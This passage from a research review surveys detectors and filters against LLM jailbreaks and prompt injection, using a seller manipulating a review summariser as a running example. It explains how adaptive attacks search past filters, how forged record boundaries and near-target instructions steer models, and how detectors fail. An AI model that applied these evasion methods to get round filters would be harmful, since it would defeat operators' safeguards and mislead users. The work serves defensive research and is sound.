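Derya and Sunar adapted GCG to search for added text that would weaken the model's refusal and lower the toxicity score. In the main test, the search produced a candidate attack for 88 of 100 harmful requests. Of these, 47 (53.4%) passed JBShield and got a harmful answer. The jailbreak score stayed high for every candidate, but that didn't matter because the toxicity score was low. After recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind, 43.6% to 64.1% of candidates still succeeded.

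Derya and Sunar then built a replacement based on the refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Earlier research had found that models' refusals depend heavily on this direction and that GCG works by suppressing it. The new detector measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, giving 15 numbers. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to those of 100 harmless prompts and, separately, to those of 100 harmful prompts. It flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate.

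A plainly harmful request can therefore pass the detector, leaving the model to refuse it. The detector is meant to catch prompts that resemble neither harmless nor harmful ones, such as the attacks on JBShield. In the model's middle layers, these attacks' alignment with the refusal direction was close to zero, between the values for harmless and harmful prompts. By the last layer, it had moved towards the values for harmful prompts. The new detector caught all 164 of these attacks. With a stricter threshold, set for a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 81%.

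Unlike the tests of T3, this study also included attackers who knew everything about the new detector, including its threshold. Derya and Sunar tried two attacks, each on 100 requests. The better one succeeded on 7 and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They explain that the attack has to suppress the refusal direction to get an answer, but this moves the 15 numbers away from their usual values for harmless prompts, and the attack has to keep them close to those values to pass the detector.

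This is a better reason to trust a detector than a high AUROC on old attacks, but the evidence covers only one model and only attacks that append optimised text to a fixed request. The detector did much worse against PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request in natural language. It missed 21 of 50 PAIR prompts, even though they were not designed to evade it. Derya and Sunar suggest that these prompts produce activations in the model much like those of harmless prompts. An attacker who combined natural rewriting with knowledge of the detector might do better than 7%.

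The conflict may also be weaker for prompt injection. A model would not normally refuse a seller's request to omit from a summary that a kettle leaks, so the attack does not need to suppress a refusal.

### What probes learned instead of intent

Detectors that use a model's activations can also fail when trained on many attacks. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish malicious prompts from benign ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on test prompts from the same collections as the training prompts, but they often missed almost all malicious prompts from other collections. One probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 99.4% accurate on test prompts from its training collections but detected only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

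Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned the form of the prompts. As a first check, they trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. It usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the familiar collections, so the probes could have done well there without any information about intent.

They then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as benign. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests so they no longer followed the original instruction pattern, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

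Particular words had a similar effect. XSTest, a collection for finding excessive refusals, includes prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as questions about killing a computer process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these harmless prompts. Yet when Wang and colleagues asked the underlying models whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5% correctly on four collections. The probes had not learned to use the models' ability to recognise harmful requests.

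Because Wang and colleagues trained these probes on both malicious and benign prompts, the results are only indirect evidence about benign-only detectors. A probe can learn the wrong difference between the two groups, which a detector trained on one group cannot do. But benign-only detectors depend on the same activations, and when Wang and colleagues plotted the two directions in which these varied most, malicious prompts and their harmless rewrites were close together. A detector that relied mainly on these directions would treat the two alike. The Mahalanobis distance could still pick up a difference in another direction if benign prompts varied little in that direction.

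### When attack examples are unnecessary

The probes' failures on unfamiliar attacks are a reason to train only on benign examples. Benign examples are also easier to get. T3 performed well on most benchmarks with just 500 of them, and a busy application could record that many in a day.

A detector trained without attack examples still depends on what attacks look like, because it can catch an attack only if the embedding or activations place that attack away from normal inputs. If two texts have the same representation, any detector based on that representation must accept both or reject both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their theory. They can calculate how many safe examples the detector needs to learn what safe text looks like, but whether this is enough to recognise unsafe text also depends on the unsafe text.

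Suppose, as a simplification, that the embedding of the seller's review is the average of the embeddings of its ten sentences. Replacing one sentence with a remark addressed to the software moves the review's embedding by only a tenth of the distance between the old sentence's embedding and the new one's. The embeddings of honest reviews of different kettles probably differ by more than that. Embedding each sentence separately would avoid this dilution but cause more false alarms, as windows do for perplexity.

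Benign-only detectors are much more reliable at catching off-topic requests than harmful ones. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the safe examples and texts on philosophy, literature or cooking as the outliers, nearly every method separated the two almost perfectly, including older ones that had failed on harmful requests. An operator could use such a detector to stop people from using a mathematics tutor as a free general-purpose chatbot, but it would help much less against a student who hid an instruction to the tutor inside an algebra problem.

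## Attacks that search against the filter, 2025 and 2026

Most tests of benign-only detectors used attacks that were not adapted to the detector being tested. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested many published defences by using language models to revise attacks against each one until an attack got past it.

### Evasion as constrained search

Let q(x) be the probability that the application does what the attacker wants when it receives the text x. If the filter has rules r₁ to rₖ, the attacker's problem is:

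maximise q(x), subject to r₁(x) and r₂(x) and … and rₖ(x)

Without a filter, the attacker only has to maximise q. The filter limits the search to the accepted set, so the attacker's best result can't be better than it would be without the filter. It can be just as good if the most effective text already satisfies every rule.

An attacker who knows the rules can test any number of drafts in private and measure how far each is from passing. If the review summariser's perplexity limit is 40, a draft that scores 45 needs a small change and one that scores 400 needs rewriting. An attacker who sees only accept or reject decisions cannot tell these drafts apart or learn which of the six rules a draft broke. This attacker needs more attempts, all of which the operator can see. Even so, a filter's decisions can reveal its rules, as *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues,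 2025) found for commercial chat systems.

Each added rule either shrinks the accepted set or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the seller with the leaking kettle has many drafts that would steer the summariser, and each of the six rules accepts half of them. If the rules accept drafts independently, one draft in 2⁶ = 64 passes them all, so the seller needs 64 attempts on average. If all six rules accept the same half, the seller needs two on average. The five rules about form are closer to the second case, because an ordinary English review usually satisfies them all. This applies only to filters that reject a text for breaking any one rule, which excludes JBShield.

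Attack programs often replace the strict conditions with a weighted sum, in which one term measures the effect on the application and another measures how acceptable the text is to the filter. AutoDAN's fluency term worked this way. A large gain in one term can make up for a loss in the other, so the attacker still has to check that the final text passes the filter.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

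*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks adapted to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | How they work | Main results for adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
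| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | mark or repeat the trusted instructions, or add a protective prompt | 95% or more |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | train the model itself on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | use a separate detector to block suspicious text | 71% to 94% |
| Secret knowledge | DataSentinel, MELON | run a hidden test that an injection should disturb | 95% for MELON; DataSentinel failed in every case |

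Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose better tokens. The team found these unreliable and tried them only on RPO. In reinforcement learning, an attacking language model proposes texts, receives a score for each, and changes its own parameters to earn higher scores. The team also gave this attacker the methods section of the paper describing each defence. In the search attack, a language model revises the most promising earlier attempts without changing its parameters. In the fourth family, people carried out the attacks.

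The researchers chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work against each defence, and the defences had different tests, so the results can't be used to rank them. They deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, arguing that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. An operator protecting something of little value may reasonably disagree.

The human tests were an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an LLM agent to find in a tool's results, watched what the agent did, and tried again. The organisers did not tell them whether a defence was in place. People and the search program both attempted 29 of the cases. At least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per case. This comparison favours the people, because it counts a success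 by any of them but gives the program only one run. Three participants attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

### Results for the four filters

Nasr and colleagues tested the filters on the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024), in which an agent carries out a user's tasks while text hidden in its data tries to divert it. For the attacks, they selected 80 cases involving workplace and travel applications. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model:

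| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The medians exclude cases where the search never succeeded. The figures for Protect AI also exclude some attacks that could not succeed because the detector misclassified the target secret as an attack and removed it.

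PIGuard resisted the search best, but the agent completed only about half as many of its users' tasks with it in place. PromptGuard barely affected either the agent's work or the attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if its operator adjusted it to an acceptable false-positive rate.

The search program received each detector's confidence score as well as its decision. An attacker who could see only the decision might need more queries. The human participants had less feedback than the program but still produced hundreds of successful attacks against the detectors.

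The success rate per submission was a poor measure of the filters in the competition. On five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it. A filter that only blocks text is very unlikely to help an attacker, so the difference probably came from who attempted each challenge and how often they resubmitted an attack that worked.

Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers trained on both benign prompts and known attacks. Google has not made the training data for Model Armor, its proprietary product, public, so none of the four is known to be a benign-only detector. A text has to look unlike known attacks to pass a classifier trained on them, but passing a benign-only detector requires looking like normal traffic, which can be much harder if the application receives only one narrow kind of text.

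The attacker's search needs only a score to improve, and a detector trained only on benign text can supply one as easily as a classifier can. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attack texts were not obviously harmful and did not openly try to override the user's instructions. The detectors could not have caught these texts without rejecting much more benign text. A detector trained on ordinary workplace messages would probably have the same difficulty.

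### Why fixed attacks had suggested near-zero success

A developer who tests a defence with a fixed list of attacks learns only whether it stops those attacks. In the extreme case, a filter that rejected the exact text of one published attack would reduce that attack's success to zero and stop nothing else. A detector trained on published attacks has the same problem to a lesser degree if the test attacks resemble the training ones.

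A developer who tests a filter only against a fixed attack may also credit the filter with the model's own resistance. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack in every case without a filter, so the attack's success rate was also 0% with each of the four filters. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini alone and in 49% to 81% with a filter.

Some developers had tested their defences with automated attacks, but these were usually general-purpose, had small computing budgets and were not adapted to the defence. *AgentDojo* had warned in 2024 that a fixed set of attacks was unsatisfactory for evaluating robustness, because it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack. Its developers meant others to add adaptive attacks to the benchmark, but many used only the attacks that came with it. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, reported a 2% success rate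 for the benchmark's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

### Training a detector against an optimising attacker

Liu and colleagues took adaptive attackers into account when they developed DataSentinel. It gives a separate language model a random seven-character key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows, which is the input under test. If the model fails to repeat the key, an instruction in the input has probably diverted it, and DataSentinel rejects the input. Liu and colleagues trained this model to be easy to divert, so that it would react to injections that a stronger model might resist.

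An attacker has to leave the detection model undisturbed while diverting the application's model. Let g be the detection model, d its instruction to repeat the key, and y the output the attacker wants from the application's model f. As before, s is the developer's instruction and x′ the contaminated data. Liu and colleagues write the attacker's problem as:

maximise −ℓ(key, g(d‖x′)) − α · ℓ(y, f(s‖x′))

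The loss ℓ is small when a model is likely to produce the desired output. The first term therefore rewards text that evades the detector, the second rewards text that controls the application, and α sets the balance between them. Training alternates between the attacker's problem and the defender's. A simulated attacker improves its text against the current detector, then the developers retrain the detector to repeat the key on clean text but not on the attacker's text. The developers ran three rounds, which took about three hours on one graphics processor.

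In its developers' tests, DataSentinel rejected almost no clean text and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. Against attacks adapted to the detector, it missed at most 6% for six of the seven application tasks. For the seventh, sentiment analysis, it missed 87% when the attacker's task was also sentiment analysis. A version trained without the simulated attacker did much worse against the adapted attacks.

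Nasr and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to attack DataSentinel. The attack had to make a model assigned to sentiment analysis detect spam instead, or the reverse. The attack evaded the detector in every case, and the model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The two tasks differed, so the exception Liu and colleagues found cannot explain the result.

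The detector had probably learned to resist too narrow a range of attacks, in both strength and form. Liu and colleagues ran their optimising attack for 50 steps, while GCG, the algorithm it used, normally runs for 500. During training, their simulated attacker could change only a short separator between the clean data and the injected instruction, and the separator it found looked random. Nasr and colleagues' attacker wrote ordinary sentences that redefined the application's task instead of openly replacing it.

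Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker one advantage, a score that included how readily the detection model repeated the secret key, which a real attacker would not know. But an attacker with a copy of the detection model could practise with other random keys, as Liu and colleagues' own test attacker did.

### Attackers trained for reuse

Optimising a new text for every target is slow, so *PISmith* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that can be reused on many tasks. The model learns from whether each attempt succeeded or failed, and the default version has only four billion parameters.

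This feedback is hard to learn from when a defence is strong. *PIPETTE* (2026) explains that such methods sample a group of candidate texts for each goal and learn by comparing their results, so they learn nothing from a group in which every candidate fails. If each candidate has a 1% chance of success, all the candidates in a group of eight fail about 92% of the time (0.99⁸). *PISmith* adjusts the training to keep the candidates varied and to make more use of the rare successes.

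*AutoDojo* (2026) compares its own adaptive attack with four earlier ones, including *PISmith*, and allows each the same number of trials on the target.

| Defence | *AutoDojo* | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 23.1% |
| DataFilter | 33.4% | 5.7% |
| PIGuard | 28.0% | 18.1% |
| Progent | 7.7% | 5.1% |

DataFilter tries to remove injected instructions from data. Testing it with only the earlier attacks would have underestimated its weakness by a factor of almost six. PIGuard roughly halved *AutoDojo*'s success rate. Nasr and colleagues found a much higher rate for PIGuard, but they used different cases and allowed up to 800 queries, so the two results are compatible. Both figures are lowest for Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use and does not depend on recognising an injection.

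Defenders can use trained attackers too. According to *PISmith*, OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models, so that each side had to keep improving, and used it to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 had several times fewer failures than the previous model on its hardest test of direct injection, with no measurable loss of general ability. Such training lowers q(x) for many texts but doesn't change which texts a filter accepts.

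### Longer attacks and layered defences

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested how long defences last against a persistent attacker. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells tools for verifying AI systems. They put three secrets in an application's instructions and had an attacking model try to extract them, with ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. Both the attacker and the application used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

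The input filter combined hand-written patterns with a language model that looked for injections. It had a critical leak in round 39. The four other separate defences, which added or rearranged instructions in the model's prompt, lasted longer, between 49 and 277 rounds. The attacker typically made little progress for a long time and then suddenly succeeded. A test that stopped after 25 rounds would have missed all five critical leaks.

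An output filter that blocked any response containing parts of the application's instructions had no recorded leaks in 500 rounds, either alone or combined with the other defences. Deep and colleagues ran each of these tests three times and report 15,000 attacks in total, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. The result also follows partly from how they measured leaks, because they counted a leak only if a response contained the secrets or other parts of the instructions word for word, which is almost exactly what the filter blocked. A response that disclosed a secret in altered form could have passed the filter without counting as a leak.

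The combination of all the defences except the output filter leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks but never gave away a complete secret. Each of those defences, used alone, had failed after fewer than 3,000 attacks. This was only one run, but it suggests that combining defences with different weaknesses can make the search much harder, even when each can be broken alone.

### A learned rule not yet tested against tailored attacks

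*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that inserts punctuation at certain relative positions in every prompt to try to disrupt jailbreaks without obscuring ordinary questions. Long and colleagues' rectifier also altered inputs, but only those that broke a rule learned from typical files, whereas AlcaTRAz learns its rule from jailbreaks. An evolutionary algorithm tries different positions and characters on 230 training prompts and keeps the combinations that make the model's answers least harmful.

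Reš and colleagues tested the rule on 33 models and 22 kinds of jailbreak. Another language model scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 10 (full compliance). The rule lowered the average score from 6.65 to 4.48 and the share of answers scoring 8 or more from 49.8% to 26.9%. On harmless questions, where a high score is good, the average fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. These questions were short and factual, so the test doesn't measure how the inserted punctuation would affect tasks such as programming.

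Reš and colleagues tested fixed attack texts, and they claim no robustness against an attacker who knows the rule. Such an attacker could calculate exactly what the model would receive, because AlcaTRAz makes the same changes every time. The attacker would then look for a text x that maximises q(T(x)), where T(x) is the rewritten text, with no condition for acceptance because AlcaTRAz rejects nothing. One of the attacks Reš and colleagues tried, which relied on random search, still had a median score of 8 after the rewriting. They note that an adaptive attacker would be most likely to use this family of attacks.

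### Secrecy and limits on attempts

An operator can make the search harder by hiding how a defence works. Nasr and colleagues tested this on MELON, which runs an agent twice, the second time with a hidden request in place of the user's, and looks for actions that occur in both runs. On a Llama model, the search attack succeeded in 95% of cases with full information about MELON and still succeeded in 76% without any. An operator can also choose a random secret, such as Anagram's mask or DataSentinel's key, which an attacker cannot learn just by reading how the defence works.

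Limiting the number of queries slows an attacker who has to search on the live application. With PIGuard in place, the successful searches on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 46 queries. A limit of ten a day per account would spread 46 queries over five days, but an attacker with five accounts could send them all in one day. A limit also doesn't slow any searching that an attacker can do on a private copy of the filter.

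### Judging whole sessions

Operators can also judge a user's whole session instead of each message separately. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure the benefits and drawbacks of doing so. They work for Lakera, which sells security software for LLM applications and runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to extract a password from a model.

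They measure security by the attacker failure rate, the share of attackers who never succeed during a session. They measure the cost to legitimate users by the session completion rate, the share of users who finish a session without a single blocked message. A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines the two:

V = (1 − λ) × attacker failure rate + λ × session completion rate

Suppose a strict filter stops 90% of attackers and lets 70% of users finish, while a lenient one stops 60% of attackers and lets 97% of users finish. With λ at 0.5, the strict filter scores 0.80 and the lenient one 0.785. With λ at 0.7, the strict filter scores 0.76 and the lenient one 0.859. The operator has to choose λ, but doing so makes explicit how much inconvenience to users a given gain in security is worth.

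A filter looks worse when its errors are counted per session instead of per message. If it catches 90% of attacks and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, the probability that it catches all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it wrongly rejects 3% of legitimate messages, only 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, of users finish a ten-message session without a rejection.

Suppose the operator ends a session after three rejected messages. The attacker's chance of succeeding within three attempts is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, compared with 65% over ten attempts. Only about 0.3% of legitimate users would have three of their ten messages rejected. In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because a user who writes in an unusual way may trigger the filter repeatedly. An attacker can also start another session.

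Pfister and colleagues tested this idea with 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in late 2024. Ending a session after three rejections stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all their defences when those defences judged each message separately. They had no real users' sessions for comparison, so they assembled artificial ones from individual prompts. The measured disruption to legitimate users depended heavily on which prompts they used. Most defences blocked a much larger share of the 60 legitimate prompts they had written to resemble attacks than of 1,000 ordinary ones.

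The game's results also support combining defences with different weaknesses. Its three main defences were a check for forbidden words, a separate language model that judged the conversation, and a detailed protective prompt. In one comparison, only 14.5% of the attacks failed against all three. Of the players who had beaten each defence separately and then faced all three together, 2.9% to 6.4% succeeded, depending on the application. But rejecting a message whenever any one defence flags it blocks more legitimate users than any other way of combining the three. For some values of λ, the best policy was less strict than this but still rejected some messages that not all three defences had flagged.

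Players also found it harder to extract the password from an application that only summarised text than from a general chatbot. With GPT-4o-mini, they beat an average of 1.01 levels per session against the summarising application and 1.50 against the chatbot. This is encouraging for the review summariser, but its operator would find it harder to judge whole sessions, because a seller who posts one review has no conversation with the summariser. The operator could look at everything posted from the same account, but a new account would have no history.

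## Injections that resemble the application's normal input, 2023 to 2026

An attacker who searches for a way past a filter usually starts with text that the filter rejects, but the seller of the leaking kettle may not have to search. The seller wants a summary that reads like any other product summary but plays down the leak, and the text that produces it can be just as ordinary. That text could be an instruction close to the application's own task, such as a remark about which complaints to cover, or a false statement that the model treats as true, with no instruction.

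### A false claim in an ordinary review

Suppose 30 buyers have reviewed the kettle and eight of them complain that it leaks, so the summary describes leaking as a common problem. The seller then posts five reviews from five accounts, each describing a recent purchase and saying that the manufacturer has redesigned the seal and the kettle no longer leaks. The new summary reports that early kettles leaked but that the manufacturer has fixed the fault. This is a fair summary of the 35 reviews, and the model has done what the developer asked.

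Each false review is fluent English of ordinary length, so it passes the five rules about form. It is also about kettles, so it passes the distance rule. The reviews are therefore in both the accepted set and the steering set, and the seller did not have to test any drafts.

Stricter rules would not solve this. Some manufacturers redesign faulty seals, so the 10,000 recorded reviews may include an honest review of another kettle with the same remark. A filter that checks only the text cannot determine whether the remark is true, because that depends on the kettle. To catch the lie, the operator needs information from outside the review, such as sales records that show whether the account ever bought the product.

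### Changing the answer or changing the task

The false reviews are better called misinformation than injections because they leave the model's task unchanged, like the fake praise that Liu and colleagues distinguished from an injection. *MINE* also separates poisoned data from injections, and the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists malicious data without a prompt as a separate threat from indirect prompt injection.

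One way to tell them apart is to imagine a careful clerk writing the summary by hand. The clerk would ignore a remark addressed to the summarising software, but would probably believe five buyers who said the leak had stopped.

If a review contains an injected instruction, a filter can solve the problem by removing it, because the model can still write a correct summary from the rest of the text. But if the reviews contain a lie, even a model that never obeys injected instructions will write a misleading summary. An operator who blames the injection filter for that summary may tighten it and reject more honest reviews without stopping the lie.

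### Instructions close to the application's task

Many tests of prompt injection use instructions unrelated to the user's request, such as one to advertise a product in an answer about medicine. A model can do well on these tests by refusing anything that changes the subject. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests instructions that change only part of a legitimate answer, and calls this near-target prompt injection. In its example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on notes that give a 10 a.m. start, and the injected instruction asks for the same announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. An instruction to leave the kettle's leak out of a product summary is of the same kind, because the result is still a product summary.

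Gong and colleagues built their benchmark, NTBench, from existing tasks. For language tasks such as question answering and summarisation, a model first answered without any injection. A generator model then received the task, the material and this reference answer. It wrote wrong answers that kept much of the reference, each paired with an instruction meant to produce it. Other pairs targeted harmful answers, such as an accurate announcement that also disclosed the organiser's private phone number.

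A changed answer may only paraphrase the original, so a language model checked whether each proposed answer to a language task was wrong or harmful. Three experts then judged a sample and, by majority vote, confirmed 91.3% of the wrong answers and 86.7% of the harmful ones.

The test covered 1,399 language tasks and seven models. Gong and colleagues inserted each instruction at a random point in a document, without any of the usual tricks for making a model obey, and warned the model that the document was untrusted. They made three attempts per task and used the same instructions for every model. An attempt succeeded if the model made the requested change and had not made it in a run without the injection. For comparison, they also made three attempts per task with unrelated instructions, drawn from an existing collection of 1,700. These are the shares of tasks on which at least one attempt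 succeeded:

| Model | Unrelated instructions | Instructions for a wrong answer | Instructions for a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

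Meta-SecAlign, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, resisted most of the unrelated instructions. On one set of summarisation tasks, instructions to give a wrong answer succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 46.5% of the time, compared with 1.0% for unrelated instructions. For every model, one attempt to get a wrong answer succeeded more often overall than three attempts with unrelated instructions.

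Some of these successes may be accidents, because Gong and colleagues compared each attacked answer with only one clean run, and a model might leave out a detail in one run but not in another. Accidents are unlikely to explain most of a rise from 0.4% to 33.0%, but a control with harmless inserted text would have shown whether they do.

They found a similar gap for agents. Across the seven models and two agent benchmarks, instructions for a wrong action succeeded in 7.5% to 43.4% of cases, compared with at most 6.3% for unrelated instructions. This comparison is less exact because wrong-action instructions counted as successful as soon as the agent made the specified tool call, while unrelated instructions had to pass the benchmark's own check of what the agent had changed.

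Gong and colleagues measured the probability a language model assigned to the answers that the attacks aimed for, but they did not test an input filter. In log-probability, the wrong answers were typically 53% to 74% closer to the legitimate answers than unrelated answers were. An input filter, however, scores the instruction rather than the answer the attacker wants. A plain sentence about the document's own subject would probably pass a perplexity limit and a distance rule. The main remaining sign of an attack would be that the sentence is a command, but honest reviews also contain commands, mostly advice to other buyers.

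### Forged records

A model often receives facts that the application supplies, such as a reviewer's star rating or a label for verified purchases, in the same string as the reviewer's own words. An attacker can write text that imitates those facts. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide an agent's data into trusted data T, which the software generates, and untrusted data U, which outsiders can write. Let f be the model, s its legitimate instructions and a the attacker's addition to U. When an ordinary injection succeeds, the model behaves almost as if a belonged to its instructions:

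f(s, T, U‖a) ≈ f(s‖a, T, U)

When the attack that they call agent data injection succeeds, it behaves as if a were trusted data:

f(s, T, U‖a) ≈ f(s, T‖a, U)

The agent continues with the user's task but relies on forged facts. In the review summariser, a review could imitate the boundary between two stored records, so that the model reads it as two reviews, one of them from a verified buyer. Choi and colleagues classify this as a form of indirect prompt injection even though the text contains no instruction. That seems right, because the model gives the attacker's words a status that the application never gave them. The model gives the five false reviews no such status, since it correctly reads them as the words of customers.

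SQL injection works only with exactly the right punctuation, so software can prevent it. Language models are less strict about where a record ends. They often treated fake boundaries as real, even when the software had marked the characters as plain text or the attacker had used different ones. Choi and colleagues tested six models on emails, calendar entries and similar records in JSON. The models returned the forged information in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases.

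In a separate test of an agent with various defences, ordinary injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but forged data succeeded up to 50.0%. Choi and colleagues explain that the usual input classifiers check for text resembling an instruction, which forged data doesn't have to contain.

A filter learned from benign reviews might do better than those classifiers. A complete imitation of a record needs repeated punctuation that few reviews contain, and incomplete imitations succeeded in only 11.8% to 20.0% of cases. Checking for that punctuation would be less useful for comments on a software project, where people often paste records and code.

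Choi and colleagues also tested a defense that relied on a secret, much as Anagram's developers had. Their software added six random characters to the end of each field's name and instructed the model to trust only fields with the right ending. This reduced the attack's success rate on the JSON tests to 3.0% or less. Removing the punctuation from untrusted text was about as effective, but it lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary questions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Neither defense would affect the seller's false reviews, because they don't contain forged fields.

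### Keeping only the relevant text

A filter can ask whether a passage helps to answer the user's question instead of whether it looks typical. *MINE* does this with embeddings. It cuts a document into passages of at least 50 characters and looks for the selection C that maximises:

−½ ln(1 − r²) − α · Var(C)

Here r is the cosine similarity between the query's embedding and the average embedding of the selected passages. It is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The first term, which estimates how much information the passages share with the query, is about 0.51 when r is 0.8 but only 0.05 when r is 0.3. Var(C) measures how far the selected passages lie from their average, and α, set to 0.4, determines how strongly the filter penalises passages that differ from the rest.

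Comparing every possible selection would take too long, so the program gives each passage a weight, improves the weights in 20 steps and keeps the passages with the highest weights. On short documents with the smallest of the three models tested, the penalty for differing passages cut the average success rate of five kinds of fixed attack from 11.96% to 0.46%.

The adaptive attacker who succeeded 23.20% of the time on long documents knew the algorithm and all its settings, and placed two passages on the document's own topic at opposite ends. On short documents, the attack succeeded only 4.76% of the time, probably because the filter keeps just five passages from a short document but 40 from a long one, so an injected passage is more likely to be kept in a long one. Under the adaptive attack on long documents, the model answered 65.13% of questions correctly, compared with an average of 89.25%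 under the fixed attacks. The filter still stopped most of the adaptive attacks, which succeeded 98.85% of the time without a defence.

These tests used questions whose answers lay in a small part of the document, but nearly every sentence about the kettle, true or false, is relevant to a summary of its reviews. The penalty for differing passages might also remove a rare complaint that buyers would want to know, such as an electric shock.

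### Comparing the tasks

In *PromptSleuth*, Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) look for the attacker's intention to add an unauthorised task, which stays the same across attacks even when the wording changes. They call this intention an invariant, though it does not come from normal runs as Daikon's invariants do.

PromptSleuth uses a language model to reduce the application's instructions and the incoming text to descriptions of tasks, each two to five words long. The model then labels each task in the input as related or unrelated to the application's own tasks. If any task is unrelated, PromptSleuth rejects the input. For an application that manages email, replying to a message is related, while sending somebody an access key is not.

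With GPT-5-mini as the detection model, PromptSleuth rejected fewer than 0.1% of benign inputs and missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks on its developers' benchmark. On AgentDojo, it rejected 2.4% of benign inputs and missed 3.4% of attacks. With an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, it rejected 14.5% of benign inputs on the developers' benchmark, because the model sometimes misclassified parts of the data as tasks. A check with GPT-5-mini took 13.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 seconds for a trivial question to the same model.

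Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PromptSleuth's short descriptions can omit the difference between two similar tasks, a weakness that near-target injections could exploit. For example, booking the cheapest hotel and booking the most expensive one are both hotel bookings. An instruction to leave out the kettle's leak might likewise become "summarise reviews". Wang and colleagues suggest defining the application's task more precisely. The developer could specify that a summary must include every common complaint, but the detector would then have to compare details that its short descriptions are designed to remove. The seller's false reviews contain no task, so PromptSleuth would have nothing to reject.

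### Proofs that some filters cannot work

The failures described so far are specific to particular filters, and a better filter might avoid them. Some researchers have tried to prove that certain kinds of filter must fail. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider any check that permits or blocks a model's inputs or outputs according to their meaning. They start from Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter can reliably identify every prompt whose program would do harm.

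The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real machines and inputs of limited length, although checking programs is difficult in practice too. A shop can avoid this difficulty by rejecting any review that contains a program.

Their second result allows for limited lengths, but it concerns outputs. It assumes that the model can encode its answer with any reversible code the user describes, and that the censor does not know which code the user chose. Any innocent-looking answer could then be a forbidden answer in code, so the censor must allow everything or nothing. Glukhov and colleagues say that this does not prove input filtering impossible.

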